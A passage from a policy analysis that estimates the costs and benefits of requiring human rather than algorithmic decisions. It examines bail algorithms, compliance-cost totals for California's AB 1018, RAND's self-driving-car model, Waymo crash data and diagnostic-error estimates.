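The term 1 − c is a particular problem because it can change sign. If people with advice achieve between 50% and 110% of the algorithm's gain, the mandate could cause a loss of half the gap or a saving of a tenth of it. Better estimates of N and G would then show how big the effect is, but not whether it is a cost or a benefit.

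These problems don't average out across fields when one field's estimate is much larger than the others. The Medicare heart-test figure is 43 times the $113 million implied for New York bail, so a 10% error in it would be more than four times the whole New York figure. A total of these estimates would consist almost entirely of the heart-test figure, which mixes ranking with stricter standards.

Researchers also don't choose tasks at random. Ludwig and colleagues say bail suits an algorithm because there are many cases, plenty of information is recorded about each, and an important decision depends on a prediction. People are more likely to outperform an algorithm in the decisions that are hardest to study, where little is recorded and they know things that no database holds, as a teacher who sees a student every day does.

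An invented example shows how large the resulting bias can be. Suppose mandates cover ten kinds of decision, and researchers have studied only the three with the best data. The mandates cost $40 million in each of those three and $5 million in each of the other seven, so the true total is $155 million. Adding up the studied tasks gives $120 million, which is too low, while applying their average to all ten gives $400 million, which is far too high. If people instead did better than the algorithm in some of the other seven, even $120 million could be too high.

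### Totals for the cost of compliance

Some recent attempts to total the cost of oversight laws count the cost of complying with them but leave out their effects on decisions. The most ambitious is Rinehart's (2025) *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The bill, AB 1018, would let people ask for a human decision in many cases and appeal an automated one. It would also require impact assessments, disclosures and audits.

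Rinehart used four language models to estimate how many hours compliance would take, converted the hours into wages and multiplied by the number of businesses that might have to comply. Most estimates for a single firm fell between $2 million and $6 million over ten years, but the full range was $620,000 to $8.3 million. One model listed 19 kinds of business that the bill would cover, and another listed 92. Rinehart's total for the whole economy runs from billions to the low trillions of dollars, even if only 5% of businesses have to comply.

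A range that wide is not much use, and the top of it is implausible. At $4 million each, 250,000 firms would have to comply for the cost to reach $1 trillion. Rinehart acknowledges that the method counts too many companies and that the totals certainly exceed the real cost. In an earlier AEI article, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, he calls compliance estimates for such laws "notoriously unreliable". California's own fiscal analysis is narrower and probably more informative. It found that the bill might cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total.

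Neither figure measures the welfare cost of human decisions. An audit of an algorithm costs money even if no one ever overrides the algorithm. A firm could spend little on compliance while its staff turned thousands of good recommendations into bad decisions, or spend a lot and prevent serious harm. Rinehart mentions that a bank might abandon automated credit scoring and lend to fewer people, which would be a welfare loss, but the totals don't include that loss.

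British officials have published similar totals. The UK government (2023) estimated that an earlier data reform bill would bring £5.9 billion in benefits, with a range of £3.3 billion to £9.8 billion. These benefits come from cheaper compliance and greater productivity across the whole bill, so they can't be attributed to its rules on automated decisions. Britain's data regulator, the ICO (2026), has drafted an impact assessment of its new guidance on automated decisions, which includes what organisations would spend on becoming familiar with the guidance.

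### Lives lost by waiting for better cars

Driving is a better subject for a national total than bail. Crashes are visible whoever is driving, miles are easy to count, and some cars already drive with nobody at the wheel. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves built to compare two policies:

| | Allow early | Wait |
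|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with the average driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect, about 90% safer |
| Years until they account for 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this pair of scenarios, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths. That figure reflects the effect of a strict safety standard, since both policies eventually allow self-driving. Permanently requiring a person to drive would lead to the full 1.1 million additional deaths.

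The early policy does better mainly because it has 20 more years to work. The model also assumes that cars improve as they cover more miles, and reach 90% safer by 2035 if they go on sale in 2020. Kalra and Groves tried 500 scenarios, and allowing the cars early saved more lives over the long term in all of them. That agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because every scenario comes from the same model. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), the online version that lets users choose their own assumptions, describes the forces behind the projections as "deeply uncertain". Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the best policy was probably somewhere between the two. (Her spouse co-founded a company that develops driverless vehicles, as RAND disclosed.)

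Recent crash data support one part of the model. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. The taxis had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, the taxis crashed 4% more often.

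Waymo's own figures cover more driving. By June 2026, it had recorded 271 million driverless miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than it estimates average drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, about three instead of 58. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week and estimates that this prevents one such crash every eight days, or about 46 a year (Waymo, 2026).

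These cars are already safer than human drivers by much more than the 10% at which the model's early policy would have allowed them on sale. But the estimate of hundreds of thousands of lives saved depends on adoption, which hasn't followed the model's early scenario. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in one city in 2020, but people couldn't buy the cars. During the IIHS study, people drove about 222 billion miles in the same areas, over 4,000 times as far as the taxis. The safety record also comes from only a few cities, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so the results can't be extended to every American road by multiplication.

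Average drivers may also be the wrong baseline for judging a rule that a person must drive. People could obey that rule in a car that brakes for them or helps them steer, so the comparison should be between a driverless car and a person with those aids. Some of the aids may not help, since IIHS notes that monitoring a partly automated car is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

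### Harm from missed diagnoses

Medicine has a national total for the harm from human error, but not for the harm from relying on people instead of algorithms. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 795,000 Americans a year (plausible range 598,000 to 1,023,000) die or become permanently disabled after doctors miss or delay a diagnosis. About 371,000 of them die.

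The researchers multiplied the number of new cases of each disease by the share that doctors miss or diagnose late, and then by the share of those patients who suffer serious harm. For stroke, 952,000 cases a year and a 17.5% error rate give about 166,000 missed or delayed diagnoses. About 94,000 of these patients, or 9.8% of everyone who had a stroke, suffer serious harm. Fifteen diseases estimated this way account for 403,000 serious harms, about half of the total. The other half is an extrapolation to diseases that the researchers didn't study individually.

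The plausible range doesn't cover every choice in the calculation. When Newman-Toker and colleagues counted only patients' main diagnoses in hospital records, the total fell to 549,000, which is below the range. Their figure for deaths is 14.1% of all deaths in the United States, while studies of hospital autopsies attribute 8.4% to missed diagnoses. The general rate at which errors lead to serious harm comes from five studies with a total of 374 serious harms. A related federal estimate of errors in emergency departments has a similar weakness because it extrapolates from four small studies in other countries, according to *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*.

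Even a perfect count of these harms wouldn't measure the welfare cost of requiring a doctor to decide. Newman-Toker and colleagues count only false negatives, so a doctor who ordered many needless tests would lower the total while harming other patients. They are also uncertain how many of the harms anyone could have prevented. Mullainathan and Obermeyer showed that an algorithm could improve testing for heart attacks, which account for about 10,000 of the 795,000 harms.

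The missing information is how doctors, with or without an algorithm's help, would compare with the algorithm alone. Suppose an algorithm deciding alone would prevent 10% of the 795,000 serious harms a year without causing new ones. Requiring a doctor to decide would then cause about 15,900 serious harms a year if doctors using the algorithm prevented 8%, but would avert the same number if they prevented 12%.
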